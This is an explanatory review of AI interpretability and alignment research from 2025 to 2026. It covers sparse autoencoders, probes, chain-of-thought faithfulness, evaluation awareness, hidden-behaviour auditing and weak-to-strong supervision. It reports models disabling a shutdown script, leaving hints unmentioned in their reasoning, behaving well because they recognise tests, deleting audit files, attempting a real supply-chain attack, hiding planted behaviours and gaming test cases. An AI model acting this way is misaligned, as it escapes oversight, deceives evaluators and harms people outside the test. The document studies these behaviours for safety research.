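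The team learned more once it asked what the method could be used for. Autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of. For example, two researchers studying why models make things up came across latents that seemed to fire only on people and things the model could recall facts about. By adjusting these latents, the researchers could make the model invent an answer when it should have said it didn't know, or say it didn't know something simple. But when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, steering vectors and linear probes did better. Google DeepMind mentions one partial exception, a study in which autoencoders were better at detecting personal information, but did worse when all the text was in English.

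The copies also stayed inaccurate. Larger dictionaries picked up concepts that smaller ones had missed, which suggests that what the copies left out contained real information, not just interference from superposition, and that a complete explanation would have to account for it. Self-repair complicated experiments on the models themselves. When a researcher switches off one part of a network, later parts often compensate, so the experiment understates what the disabled part did. Models designed to be readable, such as OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, showed no sign of becoming efficient enough to use at the frontier.

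Most interpretability methods examine a single forward pass, the computation that produces one token. By 2025, however, a model might write thousands of tokens of reasoning, call outside tools and react to the results before doing what researchers wanted to explain. In a companion post, Google DeepMind described why the usual methods fail in such cases. The model picks its tokens partly at random, and each choice affects everything after it. Researchers cannot use calculus to trace an effect back through those choices, as they can within a forward pass. If they edit one sentence of the reasoning, everything the model writes afterward may be entirely different.

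One of the simple replacements treats each sentence of the model's reasoning as a step in the computation and doesn't require looking at activations. To find out how much a sentence matters, researchers let the model continue 100 times from just before it and 100 times from just after it. If 40 of the first 100 runs and 85 of the second 100 reached the right answer, the sentence would have raised the chance of success by 45 percentage points.

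The newer models also gave the team better examples of worrying behaviour to study. Earlier models had rarely shown signs of scheming or of exploiting flaws in their training, so researchers who worried about such behaviour in future systems had few cases to work on. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, recognised safety tests often enough to make the results unreliable, and the team was struck that a steering vector made from one pair of prompts partly solved the problem.

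The admission of tactical errors weakens part of this case. If a team spends months improving a number it learns little from, its slow progress is poor evidence about whether the goal is reachable. The persistent errors in the copies and the trouble with long reasoning are better evidence, because other groups with other priorities would run into them too. Google DeepMind said it could not rule out success with more time and investment. It thought the strongest argument for the new approach was that the approach seemed to be having more impact.

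### How the new approach works

A project begins with a long-term goal, which the team calls a North Star, such as being able to tell whether a model's misbehavior reflects harmful intent or has a harmless explanation. The goal usually concerns future models, so researchers cannot test it directly. Instead, they choose a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that should track progress towards the goal. They ask whether success on this task would convince them that they had come closer to the goal. If not, they need a different task.

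Researchers then start with the simplest methods. They can ask the model questions, read its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering), or write the start of its answer, such as "My secret plan is", and see how it continues. Steering and linear probes also count as simple. Researchers design a new method only when these have failed, and then compare it with the simple ones.

In Google DeepMind's study of resistance to shutdown, a model works through a series of maths problems at a computer's command line, typing a command to get each new one. Before it has finished them all, a message warns that the computer will shut down if the model asks for another problem. The model can find the script that controls the shutdown, and sometimes disables it. Some models did so even after being told to let the shutdown happen, which looks like self-preservation.

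The proxy task was to explain this behaviour in Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team read the model's chain of thought and found no sign of a wish to survive. Gemini had conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and it sometimes put the problems first. If that explanation was right, a clearer instruction should remove the behaviour. When the team added a statement that the shutdown took absolute priority, Gemini always complied. The team stopped there, without examining the model's internals.

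The explanation is convincing for Gemini but does not hold for every model. The research organisation Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex programming models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction. Google DeepMind's researchers could not examine those models' internals, but they guessed that a model trained heavily on code might treat the script as another puzzle to solve.

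Projects can also start from curiosity, but with a time limit. The team aims to know within two weeks whether an idea is working. Until then, researchers may follow whatever interests them, as long as they stop every few days to ask what the main finding is. At the end they look for a proxy task that would confirm the finding, and they may invent the task afterwards to fit what they found. If they cannot think of one, they should move on or allow themselves one time-limited extension.

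Two researchers the team supervised began by asking what a model learns when a company trains it to reason. They compared a reasoning model with the base model it came from and measured how much the two models' predictions differed at each token. Most of the large differences came at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the model goes back to check itself. When the researchers supplied the "Wait", the base model was decent at checking too. Perhaps the training had mostly taught the model *when* to do things it could already do.

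To test this, they built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the reasoning and the reasoning model only signalled when to backtrack. At each signal, a steering vector pushed the base model to do so. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. This is better evidence than a plausible explanation of the differences between the models, because a failure would have counted against the idea.

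### What the argument takes for granted

Google DeepMind listed two premises for its approach and thought either one was enough to motivate some of it. The first is that the main goal is for AGI to go well. Someone who mainly wants to understand neural networks needs a North Star less, though the team thinks even that person should test ideas on objective tasks. The second is that the work should pay off within about ten years. The team gives extra weight to scenarios where AGI arrives in two to five years, because it most wants to influence those. Even if AGI were 20 years away, the team would expect research with frequent feedback to progress faster.

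The approach also depends on today's models resembling the first dangerous ones, which the team thinks is likely if AGI comes soon. A commenter on the post suggested that writing the start of a model's answer for it may work well now partly because current models do not try to detect it. More capable models might, in which case a proxy task on current models would favour a technique that was about to stop working. The commenter proposed teaching a model about the technique and then testing the technique on that model. Someone replying for the team was willing to build such a model to test one narrow point, but doubted that exploring it freely would reveal much about real systems.

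The new approach also gives up a possible benefit of a complete explanation, which might have let someone show that a model contains no hidden deception. In its companion post, Google DeepMind accepts that interpretability is weak at being complete or precise, and chooses goals that need neither. The team would investigate one suspicious act, such as a security hole a model left in important code, and gather evidence for and against bad intent. That is much easier than proving a model safe, but it helps only after someone has noticed something suspicious.

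### The case for curiosity

One forum commenter argued that the most important discoveries rarely have a foreseeable use. The commenter gave the example of Newton, who could hardly have predicted how mechanics would change the world, especially before he had worked it out. He would have done even worse if he had considered only plans that could succeed within ten years. The commenter thought that reasoning about impact and comparative advantage steers people away from the open-ended curiosity behind such discoveries.

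*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) made a similar case with a story about Venetian glass. In 1600 the glassmakers of Murano were making spectacles, a practical product. Galileo ground Murano glass into lenses for a telescope, and Venice's senators doubled his salary after he used it to show them ships fifty miles away. He then pointed the telescope at the sky, for no practical reason, and saw the moons of Jupiter. Bau believes AI offers a comparable opportunity to learn what thinking is, because people can now take apart a second example of intelligence.

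A reader objected that Galileo had been working on the major scientific questions of his day and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and revised the essay. The revision brings his story closer to the team's advice that researchers can follow their curiosity if they start somewhere promising and check what they find. Galileo's answer changed astronomy but was of no use to merchants, and Bau and the team still differ over what makes an answer worthwhile.

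Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, lists several smaller examples from interpretability itself in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). For example, researchers discovered induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier appearance of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next. That discovery later helped others design better state space models, an alternative to transformers.

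Google DeepMind replied that the objection might well be right. Its members disagreed about how much curiosity-driven work to do, but agreed that part of the field should do it. However, they expected that the field already had too much of it, because many researchers enjoy it most, and that the next person to join would do more good on practical problems. They said the difficulty is knowing which ideas deserve years of persistence.

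Stories about Newton and Galileo are little help in judging how often curiosity-driven research succeeds, since they leave out everyone whose curiosity led nowhere. The team's argument also has a gap, because it depends on how many people already work on complete reverse-engineering, which the team admitted it found hard to judge.

Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did the work on Sonnet 4.5 that Google DeepMind admired, finds objective tasks useful for checking a result but not much help in reaching it. One project he oversaw began with the vague question of what the "Assistant" character in a chatbot is. The researchers spent a month or two trying things before they noticed that the main direction of variation in the activations seemed to track how much the model was behaving like an assistant. They could then ask whether keeping the activations high along that direction made the model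 harder to jailbreak. They might never have got that far if they had insisted on a proxy task at the start.

Google DeepMind's explanation is that Lindsey's team has excellent judgement and is among the first to look inside new frontier models, where interesting findings are easy to come across. Most readers have neither advantage, so they need stricter limits. By that reasoning, Google DeepMind's own researchers need these limits less than most people, because they can study Gemini's internals and training records.

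### Can task scores measure understanding?

In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh raises a separate objection to judging interpretability research by scores. The research requires extra resources, yet it has to compete with methods that never look inside the model. Projects survive by winning that competition, whether or not anyone understands the model better afterwards. Yogesh thinks researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to improving the score.

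Google DeepMind had tried to answer this objection in advance by arguing that a proxy task can test understanding. Its main example was an experiment in which one group of researchers gave a model a hidden goal and other groups tried to discover it. A prediction can also serve as a task. For example, if a model's refusals depend on a single direction in its activations, removing that direction should stop it refusing.

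This is a fair answer in principle, but the hidden-goal experiment also shows how a score can mislead. The groups looking for the goal had a dataset that included a few obviously suspicious training documents. The team noted that some successful solutions amounted to an elaborate text search, and doubted that these would work on a real case.

*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the change, raises a related concern that the harder people work to improve a score, the less well it measures the goal behind it. The post had warned of the same problem. A lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" would score perfectly on a test made of such cases but miss real deception. The team's remedy is to keep trying to break its own proxy and to replace it once it stops tracking the goal. This depends on someone noticing in time, and people have little reason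 to check while the score keeps improving.

### OpenAI's defence of the ambitious goal

Leo Gao, who had led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, responded four days after the announcement with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), speaking for himself and not for OpenAI's team. He compared the simpler methods to finding a bug by having a program print messages as it runs. Each message reveals a little, and the programmer can keep a mistaken view of the program for a long time. A debugger shows the program's whole state and exposes several wrong assumptions at once. Gao thinks full understanding would also expose wrong assumptions where two explanations predict the same behaviour, as they might with a scheming model that acts well.

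His other main argument is that AGI will probably look very different from current models. People who understand why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working than people who found it by trial and error.

Gao agreed that a field needs feedback, but he thought ambitious interpretability already had it. Researchers can write an explanation of when a feature fires, replace the real activations with the ones the explanation predicts, and see how much worse the model performs. They can test a circuit similarly, by disrupting everything they claim is irrelevant. On the strictest tests of this kind, every existing method scores exactly zero. Progress therefore means passing gradually stricter tests, and Gao blamed the field for not rewarding it. A more rigorous result may not look more impressive than an older, looser one, so people have little reason to publish it.

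Gao could point to some progress. A well-known 2022 study explained one simple behaviour using more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total, and did not attempt to explain the MLPs. OpenAI's sparse models handle behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. Gao acknowledged that the comparison is not quite fair, because OpenAI trained new models to be readable while the earlier study examined an ordinary one. His next target was a readable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. He accepted that full understanding might be impossible.

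A commenter under Gao's post asked him what full understanding would mean. The commenter argued that a model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind, and that answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the model that could change the answer. If Gao would accept explanations that are much more reliable but still incomplete, the commenter saw little reason to call the work ambitious rather than pragmatic. The commenter still liked most of the research Gao described and wanted it to continue.

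Google DeepMind and Gao both want tests that can prove an idea wrong, and neither wants the other's work to stop. They disagree about which tests to trust for now. Google DeepMind wants to judge even reverse-engineering by what it achieves on practical tasks. Gao wants stricter measures of explanation, although a measure on which every method scores zero cannot yet be used to compare them. His argument about unfamiliar future systems is the harder one for Google DeepMind to answer, because no proxy task on current models can show what will happen when the models change.

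Anthropic sits somewhere between them. In an April 2025 essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the goal of building something like a very accurate MRI scanner that would fully reveal a model's inner workings, and wrote that recent breakthroughs had convinced him the field was on the right track. The essay predates the December dispute. Anthropic's researchers have also developed circuit tracing, which uses relatives of sparse autoencoders to map how features affect one another. Gao counts it as ambitious work that gives up some rigour so that it can be applied to frontier models. Lindsey's team uses learned features alongside probes and steering vectors, depending on what helps.

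### Probes and autoencoders after the change

By January 2026 probes, the simple method that had beaten the autoencoders, were in commercial use, screening requests to Gemini for help with cyberattacks. The best probes that Kramár and colleagues tested were no longer strictly linear. They passed each token's activations through a small network before scoring them. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses AI to write and improve programs, produced one of the successful designs. The selected probe made fewer errors than a language model used as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

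The researchers also combined the two using a pair of cut-offs. The system lets through prompts that score below the lower cut-off, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends only those in between to a language model for a second check. One such combination had a lower error rate than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The uncertainty was large, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

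Other developers have also adopted probes. Anthropic uses linear probes in CC++, a system for blocking misuse. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein et al., 2026) describes a probe that Reflection AI built for its Beam model. The probe has about 350,000 parameters, compared with Beam's 501 billion, and retains information from earlier in the conversation. With its threshold set to flag at most 5% of a set of difficult but harmless sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in the test, compared with 72.7% for a large language model reading the text. Running the probe on an extra chip slowed Beam's output by only 0.6%.

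The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because it was trained on more than a million passages labelled in the same way as the test. Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that people had adapted to get past Beam's defences, and estimated that the probe would cut their success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. However, the attackers in a replay cannot adapt to the probe, and Kramár and colleagues had found that their own probes did little against attackers who could adapt to them.

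Google DeepMind did not abandon sparse autoencoders. On 19 December 2025, less than three weeks after the change of strategy, it released *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a free collection of sparse autoencoders for every layer of its Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It also includes transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input so that researchers can follow a computation from one layer to the next. The work involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters in total, according to a Google DeepMind statement quoted in Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*.

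Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* released new interpretability tools but repeated that fundamental research on such tools remained a low priority for the team, which hoped other people would find them useful. The new autoencoders use the penalty on latents that fire too often, which the team had described in March, and a training method that reduces feature absorption.

Shah and Farquhar's July 2026 summary comes closest to a review of the new strategy, but it does not compare what the interpretability researchers achieved before and after December 2025.

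It is hard to say whether research on sparse autoencoders fell after March 2025, because there is no good count of the papers. Basic research on the method clearly fell at Google DeepMind, but there are signs that use of the tool, at least, grew elsewhere. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a technical paper dated six months after the March announcement, gave "a surge of recent work using SAEs" as the reason for the release. In December the Google DeepMind team still did not consider the subject neglected. Several groups published new studies of autoencoders in 2026, many of them about why the method falls short, the question Smith and colleagues had asked the field to work on.

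## Limits reported in reading and testing models, 2025–2026

In 2025 and 2026, labs reported serious limits in both reading the reasoning a model writes and testing how it behaves before release, but they kept using both methods. They have no comparable replacement for either. Google DeepMind, by contrast, could put less work into sparse autoencoders partly because linear probes worked better for one of their uses.

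When a lab reports a limit in a method it still uses, readers have to reinterpret the results it continues to publish, such as a low rate of misbehaviour for a model that recognised the test. Few readers face this problem when a team abandons a method.

### Reasons missing from the reasoning

Safety teams read a model's chain of thought to look for problems, as Google DeepMind did when Gemini interfered with a shutdown script. This works only if the chain of thought includes what determined the model's answer.

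In April 2025 Anthropic tested that condition in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. The researchers asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint added, such as a note that a Stanford professor believed the answer was A. If the model's answer changed from C to A, the hint had very probably caused the change, and the researchers checked whether the second chain of thought mentioned the hint.

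"Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models that used a hint to answer a question mentioned it in their written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of cases, and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, in 39%. The researchers hoped that more reinforcement learning on hard problems would raise the rate, since a model that needs its reasoning to succeed might write more of it down. The rate rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder one. The researchers also trained models on tasks that rewarded following a hint to a wrong answer. The models learned to do so more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six tasks they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

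Anthropic concluded that the findings cast doubt on whether reading chains of thought will be enough to catch safety problems reliably. The doubt mainly concerns chains of thought that contain nothing suspicious, which are weak evidence that nothing suspicious happened. People still have good reason to investigate when a model writes that it plans to cheat.

The hints were also very easy to use. A model can copy an answer from a note without intermediate steps, but sabotaging a large program takes planning that the model may have to write down. Two other Anthropic studies from 2025 are more encouraging about harder cases. In March, researchers reported training Claude 3.7 Sonnet to use paraphrased versions of its own reasoning. If the model had been storing extra information in its choice of words, paraphrasing should have hurt its performance, but performance held up. In October, *Training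 fails to elicit subtle reasoning in current language models* tested whether models could reason about malicious tasks without detection, and found that they could not when both their reasoning and output were monitored.

These results are compatible with the hint study, because a model can leave out a reason it never needed to write down and still be unable to work through a complicated plan in secret. But the October result was about the models of that time, and nobody had a good way to tell how far to trust a particular model's reasoning. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, published that autumn, listed this as an open question. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening.

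### Tests that a model recognises

Labs test whether a model would misbehave by inventing situations that give it the chance. In one Anthropic scenario, the model receives payments linked to the vendors it recommends and could delete the audit files that reveal the connection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused and said the scenario seemed to be a test. Across 100 broadly similar prompts, it made such remarks more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved.

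A model's awareness that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, makes a perfect score hard to interpret. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which also tested Sonnet 4.5, could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low deception rates.

Anthropic tried to measure the effect of Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested by suppressing that awareness with steering vectors. Some vectors came from pairs of descriptions, such as one of the Assistant undergoing testing and one of it talking with a user. The others were features from a sparse autoencoder, including one labelled "fake or suspicious content" that had become more active on such tests over the course of training. The researchers then steered the model away from each direction in turn.

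All the steering vectors made the model mention testing much less often, and some made it misbehave. The highest rate of misbehaviour was 8–9%, while most vectors produced either none or between 1% and 5%. Quoting only the highest rate from many vectors overstates the typical effect, though a safety team can reasonably examine the worst case. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved on about 11% of the same prompts without steering. With 100 prompts, the gap between 9% and 11% is two answers, so the worst case suggests that much of the newer model's apparent improvement on this test could have come from awareness of being tested.

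Results differed on other tests. On 50 prompts about sabotaging research, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned testing every time and never misbehaved. Steering raised its misbehaviour rate to a few percent, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4. On a test about financial crimes, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned testing only 10% of the time, and steering caused no misbehaviour. Steering had a larger effect on a snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 taken before training had finished. Some vectors raised that snapshot's misbehaviour rate above Sonnet 4's on the first test. Anthropic inferred that later training had improved the model's behaviour for reasons besides awareness of testing.

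In longer audits, where another AI system played out a scenario over several turns, steering had some bad effects. In one scenario, the model had to build a content filter and had access to user data marked "do not use". It normally left the data alone, but when the researchers suppressed the "fake or suspicious content" feature, it used the data and wrote that it was violating the policy. However, none of the steered versions scored worse overall than Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1.

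Steering a model to suppress its awareness of being tested could change the outcome even when the model had not mentioned a test. In one case, the unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files before a compliance scan, while the steered model deleted them. Anthropic took this as a sign that awareness might affect behaviour without appearing in the text. But the steered model gave no reasoning about the deletion, which is unusual when a model misbehaves without steering, so the steering vector may simply have damaged its thinking.

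Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests. It added that this need not involve strategic deception, since noticing a test might just remind a model of its ethical principles. In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, an outside commentary on the system card, Zvi agreed that recognising tests was not the main explanation. Scores had also improved in tests where the model had too little context to tell whether the situation was real.

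### Does steering measure awareness?

Adding a large enough vector to a model's activations can change its behaviour whatever the vector is supposed to represent. Anthropic checked for this by steering along ten random autoencoder features at the same strength as the chosen ones. The random features reduced the model's talk of being tested by less than the chosen features did, and they caused no misbehaviour.

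Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute later repeated the approach on GLM-5, an open model released in February 2026, in a scenario where the model can resort to blackmail. For comparison, they made vectors from pairs of sentences about unrelated things, such as the placement of books. These changed the rate of blackmail as much as the vectors meant to suppress awareness, according to Smith in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary whose account deserves some caution.

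If the finding is right, an increase in misbehaviour after steering is not enough to show that awareness had been suppressing it. Anthropic's check only partly addresses this objection. The company matched the random features to the strength of its autoencoder features, but it did not standardise the vectors made from pairs of descriptions, which are the kind the British team found misleading. It also tuned the steering strength by trial and error, and called for more systematic methods. The replication makes the Sonnet 4.5 figures harder to read as a measure of awareness alone, though it tested a different model and does not overturn them.

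Better evidence for steering comes from a model whose real behaviour the researchers knew. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, a paper from the MATS mentoring programme, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to add type hints to its Python code more often during evaluations than in ordinary use. Type hints are optional notes about what kind of data a piece of code expects. Steering made the model write code as it would in ordinary use, even when the prompt contained a clue that it was in a test. The researchers had made the steering vector from the model as it was before this training, so they had not fitted it to the habit they wanted to remove. However, they could check the result because they had planted the habit, and nobody has an equivalent check for Sonnet 4.5.

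### More realistic tests

Researchers can also try to make tests harder to recognise. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes a simulated workplace in which a model acts as a coding assistant inside an AI company. The institute built the simulation on Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool. Models said they might be in a test much less often in the simulation than in Petri itself.

The institute also investigated how models recognized the remaining tests. It ran simulations based on summaries of tasks that its own staff had given to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Models could not reliably distinguish these runs from the real ones, so the simulated setting was convincing. When asked, however, they could still distinguish the alignment tests from ordinary work. The tasks themselves must have revealed the tests, which is harder to fix because a sabotage test has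 to include an opportunity for sabotage, and most real work does not.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by the four models they tested. However, Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to take part in such research, sometimes because it involved their own training. The institute warned that its method might miss a sophisticated model that attempts sabotage only when confident of success.

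Anthropic declined to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 from a set of scenarios about blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes. According to Anthropic's explanation, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, the model often recognised the scenarios, which were all variations on three stories, and the company did not trust its behaviour in them to represent what it would do in a real emergency. This comes close to dropping a method, but it applies to only one set of tests, and Anthropic continued to test its models' behaviour.

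### The Mythos models

Models' awareness of being tested kept rising in 2026. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned testing significantly more than earlier models did, and that its activations seemed to largely distinguish tests from real use. The company had so far seen only modest effects on behaviour. Its larger model, Mythos 5, also showed significant awareness of being tested but did not always state it.

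Most of this work concerns the risk that a model will behave too well in a test. Mythos 5 showed the opposite risk in July, when it attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) during a cybersecurity evaluation at the British institute. The attack was against real people unconnected to the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations that recreated the situation. In these, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

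Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning. This seems sensible because a model that can reason its way into believing that a real target is fake is dangerous outside tests too. The incident also shows that a chain of thought can include a reason that does not hold up, as well as leave reasons out, as the hint study found.

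By November, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, it was using interpretability tools to look for evaluation awareness in its audits. An investigator with access to the model's internals reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence linked awareness to a concrete choice by the model. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the results, in which 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

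cheema's complaint is that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. The objection is fair. Readers know that awareness influenced some choice in 43% of the transcripts, but if they cannot tell whether the choices became safer or more reckless, they do not know which way to correct the results. The Sonnet 4.5 system card, for all the problems with steering, at least attempted an estimate.

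### Investigators and their tools

Labs also audit models for hidden or unintended behaviour, but these audits are harder to evaluate because nobody knows everything there is to find. Researchers therefore plant a behaviour and test whether an investigator who doesn't know about it can find it. In January 2026 Anthropic tested its own pre-release audits this way, using three models trained to sabotage the company by, for example, deleting data. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* reports that the audits can catch open sabotage, but the result is limited because nobody had trained these models to hide what they were doing.

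A larger test, *AuditBench*, followed in March. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), most of them researchers at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme, built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One praised the work of Anthropic researchers but treated everyone else normally. Another subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions.

The researchers trained four versions of each behaviour, combining two ways of teaching it with two ways of training the model to keep it secret. Half the models learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and half from documents that described it. Before the secrecy training, models taught with documents confessed when asked on about 51% of test prompts, and those taught with demonstrations on about 9%. The milder secrecy training only taught the models to imitate discreet answers. The stronger version also penalised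 confessions and cut the rates to about 2% and 1%.

The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most investigations it had one extra tool. It finished by listing up to ten guesses, and succeeded if another model judged one of them correct. The team ran 16 investigations of each model with each tool, or 896 per tool.

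| What the investigator had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat plus text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat plus user sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat plus prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat plus one of those three tools, without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat plus reports from Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

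The three best tools use only the model's inputs and outputs, not its internals. Text completion gives the model raw text to continue outside any conversation, user sampling has it write the user's next message, and prefilling supplies the opening words of its answer. They helped only once a second model wrote varied prompts and returned all the results. User sampling was especially good at exposing the model that flattered Anthropic researchers. That model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then compared how it treated people from different labs. On the versions with milder secrecy training, the investigator with this tool found the behaviour in 15 of 16 investigations of one model and 14 of 16 of the other, while the chat-only investigator rarely found it.

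Tools that examine a model's internals had mixed results. On the easiest models, which were trained on documents and had the milder secrecy training, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger secrecy training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. The most useful were activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words, and steering vectors made from confessions. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall. They helped with a model that argued against AI regulation, raising success from one of 16 investigations to eight, because the investigator could use features about governance to decide where to look. The investigator found the same behaviour 14 times with activation oracles and 15 times with two of the tools that used a helper model.

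On the hardest models, which had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger secrecy training, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and the best gained only 2.1 points. A lab that tested its tools only on the easy models would be far too confident in them.

Some tools found the right evidence but still did not help the investigator, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. The investigator often hardly used the tools, and in two-thirds of the trials with plain text completion it never tried the tool. Other tools distracted it. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed up these false leads. When it had Petri's reports to read, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did without them. With the reports, it detected a model that gave in to users who were wrong in 41 of 64 investigations,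 compared with 17 without them. However, it missed a concern for animal welfare that it had usually found by chatting with the model.

The investigator could also fail when a tool had given it a relevant clue. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that fitted only the test cases. A sparse autoencoder produced features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. This matters for the earlier arguments about sparse autoencoders because the tool had identified roughly the right subject and would have looked useful if the researchers had scored its output alone.

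The results depend on the investigator as well as the tools. Haiku 4.5 was a small model even in 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. They also warn that their main results come from one base model, Llama 3.3 70B, and that behaviours planted by brief training may be easier to find than ones that emerge on their own. A commenter on the forum version of *AuditBench* thought researchers had explored only a small part of the possible methods for looking inside models, but still counted the results as evidence against searching for new ones, because so much similar work had already produced little.

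## Training methods that failed harder tests, 2023–2026

AuditBench's tools looked most useful on the models that were easiest to audit. Several training methods similarly did well in their first tests but worse when researchers changed the data, the model or the scoring. Many of these setbacks appear partway through papers whose headline result is positive.

### Weak teachers and strong students

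OpenAI's work on weak-to-strong supervision was another approach to scalable oversight, the problem of training models whose work people cannot judge. No such models existed in 2023, so in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues replaced the human supervisor with a small model and measured how much a larger model could learn from the small model's flawed labels.

They first trained the small model, the teacher, on correct labels. The teacher then labelled new examples, making some mistakes, and the large model, the student, trained on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels to find out how well it could do, which gave a ceiling. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, compares the three:

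PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher gets 60% of answers right and the ceiling is 80%, a student that gets 70% right has a PGR of (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5. A student that copies the teacher, mistakes included, scores 0, and one that does worse than the teacher scores below 0. The measure is unstable when the gap between teacher and ceiling is small. If the ceiling were 62%, a change of one percentage point in the student's accuracy would change the PGR by 0.5.

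OpenAI's researchers had reason to expect students to beat their teachers, because a large model has already learned a great deal from reading text and the labels may only need to show it which task to do. The students did so in nearly every setting. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap when its teacher was about as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. The researchers then rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even where the teacher disagreed. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

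OpenAI's public announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), describes a small model as drawing out most of GPT-4's capabilities. That fits the results on language tasks, but the method did much worse at predicting which of several ChatGPT answers people would prefer. Of the three tasks studied, this is the closest to real safety training, in which a company trains a reward model to predict people's preferences and then uses its scores to train the chatbot. Ordinary training on the small model's labels recovered only about 10% of the performance gap between the small model and a larger model trained on correct labels, and almost never more than 20%. Letting the larger model first read the conversations, without the preference labels, raised the share recovered by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

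The third task was chess puzzles, where the weakest teachers produced a PGR close to zero. Training a chain of models, each slightly larger than the last, helped with chess, but only a little with the language tasks and not at all with preferences. None of the methods worked consistently across the tasks, and Burns and colleagues presented them as proofs of concept that they did not recommend deploying. They called their results highly encouraging, but concluded that the standard way of training chatbots on human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

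They also gave two reasons why the results might be too optimistic. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, which would make human mistakes easy to copy, whereas GPT-4 had no special practice at imitating small models. Second, GPT-4 had probably read human answers to questions like those in the tests, and knowledge that no human has written down may be harder to draw out. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, later tried several variations on the method and found possible signs of consistent improvement only with the reward for confidence.

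### AI researchers take on the problem

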